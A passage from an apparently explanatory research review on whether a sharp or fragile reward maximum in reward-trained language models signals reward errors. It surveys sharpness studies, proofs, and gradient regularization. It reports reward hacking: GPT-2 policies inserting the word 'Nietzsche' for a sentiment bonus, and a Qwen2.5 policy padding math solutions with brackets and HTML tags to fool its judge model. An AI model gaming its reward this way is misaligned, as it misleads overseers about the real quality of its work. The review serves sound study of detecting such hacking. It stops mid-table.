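Jiang and colleagues had studied only small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues studied transformers and larger datasets, using adaptive sharpness to address the rescaling objection. They found no support for either the strong hypothesis that sharpness correlates highly with test error or the weak one that the flattest models generalize well even if some sharp models do too.

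Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative. The study also included 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not identify the best of these on ordinary test images, and the flatter models consistently made more errors on sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs. One possible explanation is that larger learning rates gave flatter solutions but did more damage to what the model had learned in pretraining.

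Their experiment with BERT, an early language model, comes closest to testing the proposed warning sign. They took 50 copies that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed and had very similar accuracy on ordinary test sentences. But on one part of HANS, a set of sentences designed so that shortcuts such as checking for shared words give wrong answers, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04. Sharpness therefore did not predict which models relied more on a shortcut that the ordinary test score rewarded. None of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which might make a model rely on a shortcut more than fine-tuning does.

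Andriushchenko and colleagues then returned to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers. Among convolutional networks with the same data augmentation settings, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the researchers normalized the networks' outputs. For vision transformers, it was as low as −0.68. Sharpness mostly varied with the learning rate, whether or not a higher learning rate helped.

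The paper also includes a hand-worked analysis of a simple regression model, in which the right measure depends on the data. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness in this model equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. The sum is a good guide to generalization if only a few inputs matter, but the largest is better if most inputs matter about equally. A tester therefore cannot tell which measure to trust without already knowing what kind of solution is correct.

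### What newer work adds

These studies are now several years old, and neither covered models that write text. Newer work on classifiers and theory has mostly strengthened the doubts. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that regularization, including SAM itself, often leads to sharper minima, which can come with better generalization and calibration. In a synthetic task, tightening the boundary between two classes increased sharpness even in models that generalized perfectly. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs problems in which flat solutions fail on new data and sharp ones generalize perfectly. But *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure that, according to its full title, correlates strongly with generalization.

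There is less evidence on language models, and some of it favours flatness. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) cites two studies in which sharper models performed worse after fine-tuning, both on the new task and on others. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) says that researchers have barely discussed the correlation between flatness and generalisation in LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights.

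Model size may matter too. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that as models grow, they become able to tolerate Gaussian noise up to a certain level without losing abilities. If the same is true of trained policies, that is another reason to test them at several noise levels.

### Fragility from long pretraining

Language models can also become fragile for reasons that have nothing to do with a faulty objective. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights:

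w̃ = w + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance of the weights' random initial values, so a layer that started with larger weights received more noise. γ set the overall noise level. The researchers measured perplexity on web text before and after adding the noise. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.

At any fixed noise level, the damage grew steadily with the amount of pretraining, even though the models kept improving before noise was added. At first the improvement outweighed the growing sensitivity, so perplexity after noise fell with longer pretraining, but past some point it rose again. The rise began earlier in pretraining when more noise was added.

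Springer and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. If the network has d inputs and d outputs, learning a feature of strength s reduces the ordinary loss by s², but the noise can then disrupt that feature, which adds about 2dγ²s to the loss after noise. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this added loss is 0.5s. Learning a feature of strength 2 therefore reduces the ordinary loss by 4 and adds 1 back under noise, which is still a net improvement, while learning a feature of strength 0.1 reduces it by only 0.01 and adds 0.05, which makes the loss after noise worse. All of these features are real, and the network becomes more fragile simply because it has learned more of them.

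Fine-tuning had much the same effect as noise. At a fixed learning rate, it did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each of six tasks, long enough pretraining still worsened the fine-tuned models' predictions of web text in four of the tasks, and their performance on the task itself in two.

The effect also appeared in OLMo-1B, a publicly released model with about a billion weights. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Before tuning, the longer-trained version had been better. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens.

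Rofin and colleagues added noise to public checkpoints of five language models and measured how far the models' predictions moved, in KL divergence. Two of the models, SmolLM3 and Apertus, were trained at a constant learning rate that was lowered only at the end. Their sensitivity stayed flat during the constant phase and jumped when the learning rate came down. For SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same time. Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning-rate decay drives the effect, rather than the number of tokens alone, though they do not claim to have proved causation. The number of tokens may still matter, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models and still found that the longer-trained ones were more sensitive.

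Developers can reduce this kind of fragility. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li et al., 2026) found that models pretrained with SAM were less sensitive to Gaussian noise. In one comparison, fine-tuning on computer code raised a SAM model's loss on web text by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary model that had learned the code equally well. The researchers also took an existing model with a billion weights and used SAM for a final stage of 50 billion tokens. It scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, slightly below the 43.2 of a model that had finished training in the usual way. But it lost 31% less of its performance after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40% less when the researchers compressed its weights to 4 bits each. Very high learning rates also made the pretrained model worse but less fragile.

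These experiments involved no reward model, and the more fragile model was often the better one before anyone modified it. A tester who assumed that fragile checkpoints are bad would have rejected the best pretrained models. Testers could make the same mistake with reward-trained policies if those policies inherit sensitivity from their starting models, or if a falling learning rate makes them sharper towards the end of training. Neither Springer and colleagues nor Watts and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, so how much of the sensitivity carries over is unknown. It would be sensible to measure the starting model's sensitivity too, and to compare only policies trained with the same learning-rate schedule.

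### What carries over to reward training

Even where flatness does predict generalization, it concerns the gap between training and test scores on one objective. For a policy, the two gaps add up as follows:

true reward on new prompts − proxy reward on training prompts
= (proxy reward on new prompts − proxy reward on training prompts)
+ (true reward on new prompts − proxy reward on new prompts)

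If we scale the proxy reward to lie between 0 and 1, a PAC-Bayes bound can limit how far it falls on new prompts, which is the first bracket. Overoptimization is in the second bracket, which the bound does not limit. Suppose a policy answers every prompt with something like response C from the earlier example, which had a proxy reward of 0.64 and a true quality of 0.4. The policy scores 0.64 on both old and new prompts, so the first bracket is zero and the second is 0.4 − 0.64 = −0.24. If the policy gives this kind of answer with near certainty, a small weight change may hardly affect what it writes, so it could be both flat and badly overoptimized.

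Foret and colleagues randomly changed some of the training labels in CIFAR-10, trained networks on the resulting data and tested them on correct labels. With 40% of the labels corrupted, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy and SAM, which trains for flatness, reached 93.4%. With 80% corrupted, the figures were 26.2% and 77.9%. Training for flatness therefore gave much better results on the true objective, predicting correct labels, even though the training objective was to fit the corrupted ones.

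This is encouraging for the fragility hypothesis, but the errors in the label-noise experiment were random. No pattern connects the mislabelled images, so a network can fit them only by memorizing each one. A reward model may have some errors like this from noisy human comparisons, and flatness might help a policy avoid them. But a reward model that overrates apologies makes the same mistake on many prompts, and a policy can exploit it by learning one simple behavior. The experiment gives no reason to expect that behavior to be fragile.

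## Why a sharp reward maximum might imply an inaccurate reward

Two arguments suggest that a policy should become fragile when it exploits a systematic mistake in its reward. The forum post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* gives an informal argument based on how shortcuts work. Ackermann and colleagues give a mathematical argument, which they prove for a simpler kind of policy than a language model.

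### The intuition about shortcuts

The post's author argues that fluent, relevant and coherent text depends on a complicated relationship among all of a policy's word choices, so using a few words more often should not improve it much. If such a small change raises the reward sharply, the reward is probably measuring something else. In one of the post's experiments, a score for positive sentiment normally stayed below 0.5 but jumped to 1.0 whenever the text contained the word "Nietzsche". A policy could therefore double the best score it could otherwise get by learning to produce that word, and a similarly small change in the other direction would remove the word and lose the gain.

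A commenter on the post compares this to a mathematics test. A student who does the work and normally gets 80% might get 60% when tired. A student who cheats might get 100% when alert, but when tired is likely to be caught and get nothing. Another commenter replied that it would be very convenient if only bad plans needed precision, but doubted that this is true. A defender of the idea called it "a heuristic, not a proof".

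In another example from the discussion, the honest plan is the fragile one. A pilot earns 100 points for landing on an aircraft carrier, loses 1,000 for crashing and gets 0 for ejecting safely. If the pilot needs ten seconds to react to a mistake, landing is the sharp plan and ejecting is the safe one. If the pilot can react in a tenth of a second, landing is no longer sharp because the pilot can correct mistakes. Cheating can also become safer if the student is so much more capable than the teacher that even a clumsy attempt succeeds. Fragility therefore depends on the policy's abilities as well as on errors in the reward, and a more capable policy may also be better at finding the few exploits that aren't fragile.

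Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that how much reward a small change of policy can gain depends on how quickly high scores become rare among the starting policy's responses. If they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, the distribution is heavy-tailed, and some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose one response in a million scores 1,000 points above average. Raising its probability to 1% gives a KL divergence of only about 0.08 and adds 10 points to the average. With a light-tailed distribution, the possible gain shrinks to zero along with the KL divergence. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.08 can add at most 0.4 points.

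The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. When a 7-billion-weight reward model scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by about 13, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. So the most extreme shortcuts were missing from these reward models, though milder ones may have been present. Gaining reward with little KL divergence would also point to an error only if true quality is light-tailed, because a correct reward with a heavy tail would allow the same gain.

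This argument is about small changes in what a policy writes, but the proposed test makes small changes to its weights. The post's author doubts that the intuition carries over directly, because weights and behaviour are related in such a complicated way that sharpness in one may not be detectable in the other. The author expects the connection to be closest in the network's last layer, which determines the probabilities of the next word.

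### From weights to actions

Ackermann and colleagues base this step on a robot control theorem from Lee and Yoon's *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In that setting, an action is a list of numbers, such as the forces to apply at each joint. The policy computes a mean action for each situation and adds Gaussian noise with fixed covariance.

A small weight change ε moves the mean action by about Mε, where M is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the mean action with respect to the weights. Moving the mean of a Gaussian shifts every action drawn from it by the same amount. So if the average reward stays constant under every weight change of length E or less, it also stays constant under every action shift those changes can produce. Lee and Yoon conclude that a policy at a flat reward maximum tolerates errors in its actions. Ackermann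 and colleagues relax the condition by letting the average reward fall by up to a small amount L̂, written L in the earlier definition of flatness.

The theorem doesn't establish how large an error the policy can tolerate. Lee and Yoon give an upper bound of about ‖M‖E on the radius, where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector, but a guarantee needs a lower bound. Suppose a unit change in one weight moves the action by 1, and a unit change in another moves it by only 0.01 in a perpendicular direction. If E = 1, flatness covers shifts of up to 1 in the first direction but only 0.01 in the second, so the radius that is safe in every direction is about 0.01, although ‖M‖E is 1. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the weights can move the action in every direction, which makes the safe radius greater than zero but possibly very small.

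Lee and Yoon tested the idea on three simulated walking robots. They trained one set of policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and another with PPO plus SAM. The SAM policies were flatter. On the HalfCheetah robot, the top Hessian eigenvalue was 276 with SAM, compared with 15,193 for ordinary PPO. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the robots' actions, the ordinary HalfCheetah policy lost 69% of its reward and the SAM policy lost 24%. On Walker2d, the losses were 88% and 60%.

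One of their experiments comes closer to the problem of inaccurate rewards. They added random noise to the reward during training, then measured how well the robots did on the correct reward. The ordinary Walker2d policy's score fell from 4,780 with clean rewards to 2,204 with noisy ones, while the SAM policy's fell only from 5,120 to 4,226. But like the corrupted image labels, these errors were random and averaged zero, so a policy had no consistent mistake to exploit.

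### From a flat maximum to few sharp pairs

Ideally, Ackermann and colleagues would train a policy to earn proxy reward while penalizing the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own responses. Computing that penalty would require new human comparisons throughout training, so they looked for a property of the policy they could use instead.

Their argument concerns pairs of responses that the policy draws independently for the same prompt. We can call a pair sharp if the responses are no more than a distance δ apart but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Proposition 3.3 limits how often a policy at a flat maximum produces sharp pairs. It assumes that the proxy reward is β-smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of distance between responses. The proof has four steps:

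1. Let D be a distance by which the mean response can shift in any direction without lowering the average proxy reward by more than L̂. If the average reward has slope g at the mean, moving straight downhill for a distance D loses at least gD − βD²/2. The loss cannot exceed L̂, so g is at most L̂/D + βD/2.
2. That slope belongs to the reward averaged over the policy's noise Z, which is the difference between a sampled response and the mean one. The slope of the proxy itself at the mean can be steeper by up to βm, where m is the average length of Z. Adding this gives an upper limit G.
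3. Within a distance r of the mean, the slope is at most G + βr. Two responses in this region that are no more than δ apart can differ in reward by at most (G + βr)δ. We choose r to make this equal to K.
4. Every sharp pair therefore includes a response more than r from the mean. The chance that at least one of the two responses is that far out is at most twice the chance for a single response.

Altogether, as long as K/δ is greater than G,

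P(sharp pair) ≤ 2 · P(‖Z‖ > r)

with r = (K/δ − G)/β and G = L̂/D + βD/2 + βm

For example, suppose responses vary along one dimension and Z has a standard deviation of 1, so m is about 0.8. Let D = 1, δ = 1, K = 2 and β = 0.5. If L̂ is 0.1, then G is about 0.75 and r is 2.5, so at most 2.5% of pairs are sharp. If L̂ is 0.6, then r falls to 1.5 and the limit rises to 27%. The less flat policy has a weaker guarantee, but it does not necessarily produce more sharp pairs.

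### From sharp pairs to reward errors

Proposition 3.4 needs an assumption about the true reward R\*, namely that it is L-Lipschitz. This means that the true rewards of two responses never differ by more than L times the distance between them, so responses no more than δ apart have true rewards within Lδ of each other. If the proxy puts them more than K apart, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. Ackermann and colleagues prove that

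excess Bradley-Terry loss ≥ 2 · [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² · P(sharp pair)

The excess is the proxy's loss on pairs from the current policy minus the true reward's loss on the same pairs, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose that K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and 10% of pairs are sharp. For a sharp pair, people choose the better response at most σ(0.5) = 62% of the time. The proxy predicts that they will choose its favourite at least σ(2) = 88% of the time, so its prediction is off by at least 26 percentage points. The excess loss on a pair is the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, which is always at least twice the squared difference between them:

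2 × (0.881 − 0.622)² × 0.1 ≈ 0.013

This minimum of 0.013 is small compared with 0.69, the loss from guessing every comparison at random, but the actual value could be higher. The exact KL divergence for a choice made 62% of the time but predicted at 88% is 0.22, which would give 0.022, and the proxy may also make errors on the other 90% of pairs.

A proxy reward can have a large excess loss without causing overoptimization. If the proxy is four times the true reward, a pair with true rewards 0.5 apart has proxy rewards 2 apart, which makes it a sharp pair with an excess loss of 0.22. But the proxy still ranks every response correctly, so a policy that maximizes it also maximizes the true reward. The proposition does not distinguish exaggerated differences from wrong rankings.

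The loss can also miss overoptimization because it compares a policy's responses only with each other. In the earlier example with three responses, the proxy was wrong to rank C above A. If a policy always writes C, both responses in each pair are the same, so their rewards are equal under any reward function and the excess loss is zero. Comparing A with C would reveal the mistake, but this policy never produces A. More generally, if all of a policy's responses share a feature that the proxy overrates by the same amount, the error cancels out of every comparison.

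### Testing the assumptions on language

A language model samples words from a fixed list rather than adding Gaussian noise to a mean response. Changing its weights changes the probabilities of those words without moving any response to a nearby one. The argument's step from weights to actions therefore fails for language models, because flatness depends largely on how concentrated the policy's probabilities are.

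For example, suppose a policy writes either an exploit or an ordinary response, and the exploit earns g more proxy reward. If a single weight w sets the probability of the exploit to p = σ(w), the average reward changes at a rate of p(1 − p)g as w changes. That rate is 0.25g when the policy uses the exploit 50% of the time and about 0.001g when it does so 99.9% of the time. The policy is about 250 times as sensitive at 50%, even though the reward gap and the distance between the two texts are the same in both cases.

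Lee and Yoon tested their method on two simple games with a few discrete actions, adding noise to the numbers from which the policy computes its action probabilities. In CartPole, a game about balancing a pole, the noise lowered ordinary PPO's score from 500 to 464 and the SAM version's to 481. This suggests that flat policies tolerate changes in their probabilities, but the experiment does not test whether neighbouring actions earn similar rewards, which the proof requires.

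The smoothness assumption is also demanding. In the numerical example, raising β from 0.5 to 2 makes the guarantee useless, because the upper bound on the probability of a sharp pair is above 1 even with a perfectly flat maximum (L̂ = 0) and the most favourable D. A reward that jumps when a particular word appears has a very large β, or no finite β if the jump is discontinuous. The proof therefore works best for proxies without sudden jumps, although sudden jumps are the kind of error that the shortcut intuition describes.

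More dimensions make this worse. If responses are points in a space of 1,000 dimensions and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each, the length of Z is about 32. Both βm and βr are then at least about 16 when β = 0.5, so the guarantee covers only pairs whose rewards differ by more than about 32 per unit of distance. Less noise would help, but it is unclear what the noise would correspond to in a language model.

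Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument uses a Gaussian policy and a distance that is hard to define for text. They present the language model experiments in the next section as evidence that the result carries over to text.

Image generation comes closer to meeting the assumptions. An image is a list of numbers, so it is easy to define the distance between two images and to score a slightly changed copy. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 against a model of human preferences. They tracked sharpness, measured as how far the score fell when they changed each image slightly in the direction that lowered the score fastest. As sharpness increased, the images scored worse on two other preference models, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67.

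This supports the idea that a sharp reward is often wrong, at least where small changes to an output are easy to define. But the comparison came from a single training run, so both quantities may simply have changed with time. The judges were other reward models rather than people. Kim and Sim chose a one-step search for the worst nearby image because it correlated best with generalization, which may have made the link look stronger than it is. They also measured sharpness by changing the images, so the correlations do not show whether perturbing the generator's weights would have revealed the same problem.

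### Exact answers and semantic distance

The assumption that the true reward is smooth is hardest to defend in mathematics. Two solutions can be identical until the last line, where one gives 12 and the other 13. If 12 is correct, the second solution should get a much lower reward, even though it differs by only one symbol.

A numerical example shows the problem. Suppose a correct answer is worth 2 points and a wrong one 0, and the distance between texts depends on how many symbols differ, which puts these two solutions 0.1 apart. The true reward then changes by 2 over a distance of 0.1, so L is at least 20. With δ = 0.1, Lδ is at least 2, and Proposition 3.4 counts only pairs whose proxy rewards differ by more than 2. A proxy that also scores correctness from 0 to 2 cannot produce such a pair. Even if it reversed the scores for every right and wrong answer, the proposition would still give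 a minimum excess loss of zero.

Ackermann and colleagues raise this objection themselves, accepting that someone could argue the true reward in reasoning tasks should be nonzero only for one correct answer in one specific format. They reply that it is reasonable to measure distance in a "semantic space", where texts with similar meanings are close together. The answers 12 and 13 would be far apart in that space, while two copies of the same wrong solution, one with some extra brackets, would be close. If 12 and 13 are at least 1 apart, L can be as low as 2, and responses within 0.1 of each other should have true rewards within 0.2 of each other. A judge model that scores the version with brackets 1.5 points higher has then made an error that can be counted under the proposition.

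The reply works well for formatting exploits, because formatting can change a great deal without changing the meaning. For errors about correctness, it depends on measuring semantic distance accurately enough. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the internal representations of the language model being trained. Those representations would have to separate right answers from wrong ones even when the texts are almost identical.

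Current embedding models turn texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings end up close together, but they often fail to capture differences between numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 of these models on questions such as who owns more than 15% of a company. Each question came with two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from chance. The average rose to 62% for decimals such as 0.8, where the best model reached 74%, but fell to chance for four-digit whole numbers.

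Deng and colleagues tested finished embedding models rather than the internal representations of a policy during training, which may track numbers better. Models built from large language models scored higher than older types, at 56% compared with 51%. Even so, a tester can't assume that a standard text embedding provides the distance the argument needs. And a distance that always separated correct answers from incorrect ones would already contain much of the information that the true reward is supposed to provide.

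### From fragility back to the reward

The fragility hypothesis infers an inaccurate reward from a sharp maximum, but neither proposition justifies that inference. Proposition 3.3 shows that flatness limits the number of sharp pairs, and Proposition 3.4 shows that sharp pairs imply errors in the proxy. Together, they show that a flat maximum removes one source of error. A policy that is not flat may have many sharp pairs or none, because Proposition 3.3 does not apply to it.

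A weaker connection could still make fragility useful as evidence of reward error. If a policy often produces sharp pairs, Proposition 3.3 implies that it cannot be at a very flat maximum, and Proposition 3.4 implies that its proxy is inaccurate. Under the assumptions of the proof, sharp pairs therefore lead to both fragility and reward error, so finding one should make us think the other is more likely. How much more likely depends on how often policies are fragile for other reasons.

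Lee and Yoon's experiments show that a reward maximum can be sharp even when the reward has no error. The ordinary HalfCheetah policy, with its top eigenvalue of 15,193, was trained on the simulator's own reward, which was also the measure of success. In another task, an agent had to get past two obstacles to reach a goal. Ordinary PPO tended to take the shortest path, through the narrow gap between the obstacles, where a small error could cause a collision. The agent trained with SAM kept a safer distance. The shortest path was fragile because the reward correctly penalized small mistakes there.

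Inferring that a reward is accurate because its maximum is flat also has problems. Ackermann and colleagues point out that their proof does not rule out flat maxima where the proxy is wrong. A flat landscape can also result from a reward that hardly distinguishes between the policy's likely responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that when the proxy rewards of those responses have low variance, the gradient and higher derivatives of the training objective become small. This result applies to language models that choose words one at a time, and it does not require Gaussian actions or a distance between texts.

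A simple case shows why. Suppose that a policy has a separate weight for each possible response, and these weights determine the responses' probabilities through the usual softmax formula. The derivative of the average reward with respect to one weight is then

pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the probability of that response, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, every derivative is close to zero, whether the small differences that remain are right or wrong. Razin and colleagues show that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can produce a landscape so flat that training makes almost no progress. A much less accurate reward model can raise the true reward faster if it separates the likely responses more clearly. In some of their experiments, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward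 itself, because the proxy gave the policy a steeper slope to follow.

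## Sharpness measured and reduced during reward training

Direct measurements of sharpness in reward-trained language models come mainly from the paper by Ackermann and colleagues and the forum post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*. Both found sharp maxima and reward errors together, though in small models. Other experiments make policies flatter during training and check whether their true reward improves. These are weaker evidence about whether sharpness can help detect overfitting, because a method that flattens a policy may improve it for some other reason.

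### Sharpness during a summarization run

Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a public language model with a billion weights, to summarize Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-weight gold reward model to label 278,496 pairs of summaries from the starting model, then trained a smaller proxy reward model on these labels. They trained the policy with a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt, here eight, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. At regular intervals, they also replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy, a step they call a reference reset.

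During the run, they tracked the proxy reward and the gradient norm. For each checkpoint, they measured sharpness by sampling 32 weight changes and taking the largest drop in average proxy reward. They also had the policy write new pairs of summaries, labelled these with the gold model, and computed the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on them.

After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and Bradley-Terry loss fell together. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the gradient norm is related to both sharpness and the accuracy of the proxy.

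This is the most direct evidence for the fragility hypothesis in a language model, but it comes from a single run. Neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so the run amounts to a few independent observations, roughly one per reset. All three quantities also depend on the time since the last reset, so they would move together even if none of them affected the others.

The timing also counts against using sharpness as a warning sign. Sharpness was high while the policy was learning quickly and low after its reward had stopped rising, so a tester who rejected sharp checkpoints would have rejected the ones where training was making the most progress. The comparison used the proxy's loss rather than the gold score of the summaries, so it does not show that the sharper checkpoints produced worse summaries.

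The Bradley-Terry loss can fall without the proxy getting better at ranking. Suppose a proxy picks the better of two summaries half the time, and its scores for them differ by 3. Its average loss is then about 1.55, because half of its confident predictions are wrong. If the policy's summaries become more alike, so that the scores differ by 0.5, the loss drops to about 0.72, although the proxy is still right half the time. Reward training often makes responses more alike, which could account for part of the fall in loss after each reset.

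### The gradient norm when a policy fools its judge

In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Part of the reward came from a judge, a related model with 1.5 billion weights, and the rest from fixed checks on formatting. Given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's solution, the judge rated the solution's correctness from 1 to 5.

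Without regularization, the judge's scores rose steeply while accuracy on test problems peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had learned to add excessive brackets and new HTML tags to its solutions, and the judge gave these solutions high scores. The gradient norm increased as this began.

We would expect a rise like this when a policy takes up any rewarding new behaviour. In the earlier example of a policy that chooses between an exploit and an ordinary response, the slope was steep when the policy used the exploit half the time and almost zero when it nearly always did. The same would happen if the new behaviour were a real improvement. A developer might therefore use the gradient norm to detect when a policy's behaviour is changing, but not to judge whether the change is bad, and the norm could be low again by the time the exploit is established.

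Practitioners already use the gradient norm as a general warning sign. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists spikes in the gradient norm among the signs that appear 30 to 100 steps before most failed runs visibly break. The others include less varied output, a shrinking spread of rewards and a jump in KL divergence. Ackermann and colleagues warn that monitoring the gradient norm could be misleading if a proxy has maxima that are flat but wrong.

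### GPT-2 agents and the word "Nietzsche"

The main experiment in *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* tests a training method and does not measure sharpness. At each position in a text, the method estimates the advantage of the policy's most likely word, meaning how much more reward that word should bring than a randomly sampled one. If the advantage is unusually large, training makes the word less likely, which is meant to steer the policy away from shortcuts before it depends on them.

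The author trained 50 copies of GPT-2 small, an early language model, with this method and 50 with ordinary training. The reward was the sentiment score described earlier, which jumps to 1.0 when the text contains "Nietzsche". Ordinary agents ended up using the word in 85% of their texts, compared with 26% for agents trained with the new method. The latter mostly scored below 0.5 but began to exceed it near the end of training, so the method may only have delayed the exploit.

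The two groups did equally well on the sentiment score without the bonus, which the author used as the true reward. The ordinary agents had exploited the reward they were trained on, but this had not measurably lowered their true reward. The author suspects that a score that punished repetition would have shown a drop. One commenter objected that the test suited the method, because the reward had a single bonus word and the method penalizes a single word at each step.

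The sharpness measurements come from a follow-up with ten agents trained on an exploitable reward and ten trained on an honest one. The author moved each agent's weights along the top eigenvector of the Hessian and plotted the training objective at each step. The two groups looked similar for small steps, but larger steps showed that the hacking agents were on what the author calls a mountain and the honest agents were on smaller hills.

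When the author changed only the last layer's weights, the honest agents' objective hardly changed, while the hacking agents' objective fell steeply in one direction. The last layer also accounted for a much larger share of the total change in the hacking agents than in the honest ones. This fits the author's expectation that any link would be clearest in the last layer.

The two groups had different rewards, which complicates the comparison. The exploitable reward had no upper limit, and the hacking agents wrote the bonus word incessantly, so a large weight change could reduce their reward far more than it could reduce the honest agents' reward. A contrast at large steps therefore comes partly from the rewards themselves. It is hard to say how much of this effect appears in the plots, because they show a training objective calculated from advantages. The two groups reached similar values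 of that objective, even though the hacking agents earned far more reward.

Steep drops on one side also suggest that the hacking agents were on a slope rather than at a maximum, which a worst-case test would count as fragility. A cleaner experiment would train all agents on the same reward and compare those that found the exploit with those that did not. The 100 agents from the main experiment come close to this, since they shared a reward with a fixed upper limit, but the published plots cover only the follow-up agents. The author presents the work as a proof of concept. One commenter liked the demonstration but thought it far from convincing enough to justify further investment.

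### How gradient regularization works

Ackermann and colleagues' main proposal is to penalize the gradient norm during training. If J(w) is the average proxy reward, the policy is trained to maximize

J(w) − (γ/2)‖∇J(w)‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update has four steps:

1. Generate responses, score them and compute the gradient g₁ at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a little way downhill, to w − εg₁, where ε is normally 0.001.
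3. Compute the gradient g₂ there, using the same responses and scores.
4. Return to w and update the policy with g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁).

In the mathematics experiments, computing the second gradient lengthened an update by about 0.09 seconds, a tiny fraction of the time needed to generate the responses.

In those experiments γ was also 0.001, so γ/ε is 1, g₁ cancels, and the policy follows only g₂, the gradient at slightly worse weights. This is almost the same as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), except that SAM moves a fixed distance in step 2, while here the distance is proportional to the length of g₁. For a 1.5-billion-weight model trained to follow instructions, the best γ was 0.03, which makes the update 30g₂ − 29g₁.

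The penalty is zero at an exact maximum, however sharp, so it has to act on the way there. The two-response example gives an idea of how. Suppose again that a single weight w sets the exploit's probability to p = σ(w), and that its lead in proxy reward is g. The penalty multiplies the ordinary update by

1 − γg · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

With γ = 1 and p = 0.1, a response with a lead of 1 point spreads 7% more slowly than it would without the penalty, and one with a lead of 10 points spreads 72% more slowly. Once p passes 0.5, the correction changes sign and speeds up the spread.

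In this example, regularization works against any response whose reward is suddenly much higher, whether or not the higher reward is deserved. With a reward lead of 10, the update never falls below 4% of its normal size, so the policy still reaches the exploit, but later. If the lead is more than about 10.4, the correction outweighs the slope at some point below p = 0.5, and a policy that rarely uses the exploit at first never adopts it.

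### Reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues also argue that reference resets regularize the gradient indirectly. Researchers had introduced resets to stop the KL penalty from overwhelming the reward in long training runs on reasoning tasks, and they reset the reference whenever the reward stagnated. Ackermann and colleagues instead reset it after a fixed number of updates, usually 200. They found that it helps to keep training well after the reward stagnates before resetting, because the gradient norm doesn't fall much until then.

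On paper, resets should be no different from a weaker penalty. If each round of training reaches its exact solution, the policy after the first round is proportional to π₀ exp(r/λ). The second round starts from that policy and multiplies it by exp(r/λ) again, and after k rounds the policy is proportional to

π₀ exp(kr/λ)

A single round with penalty strength λ/k has the same solution, so any difference in practice must come from how training reaches it.

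There was a large difference in practice. The table shows how often the gold reward model preferred a model's summaries to reference summaries.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
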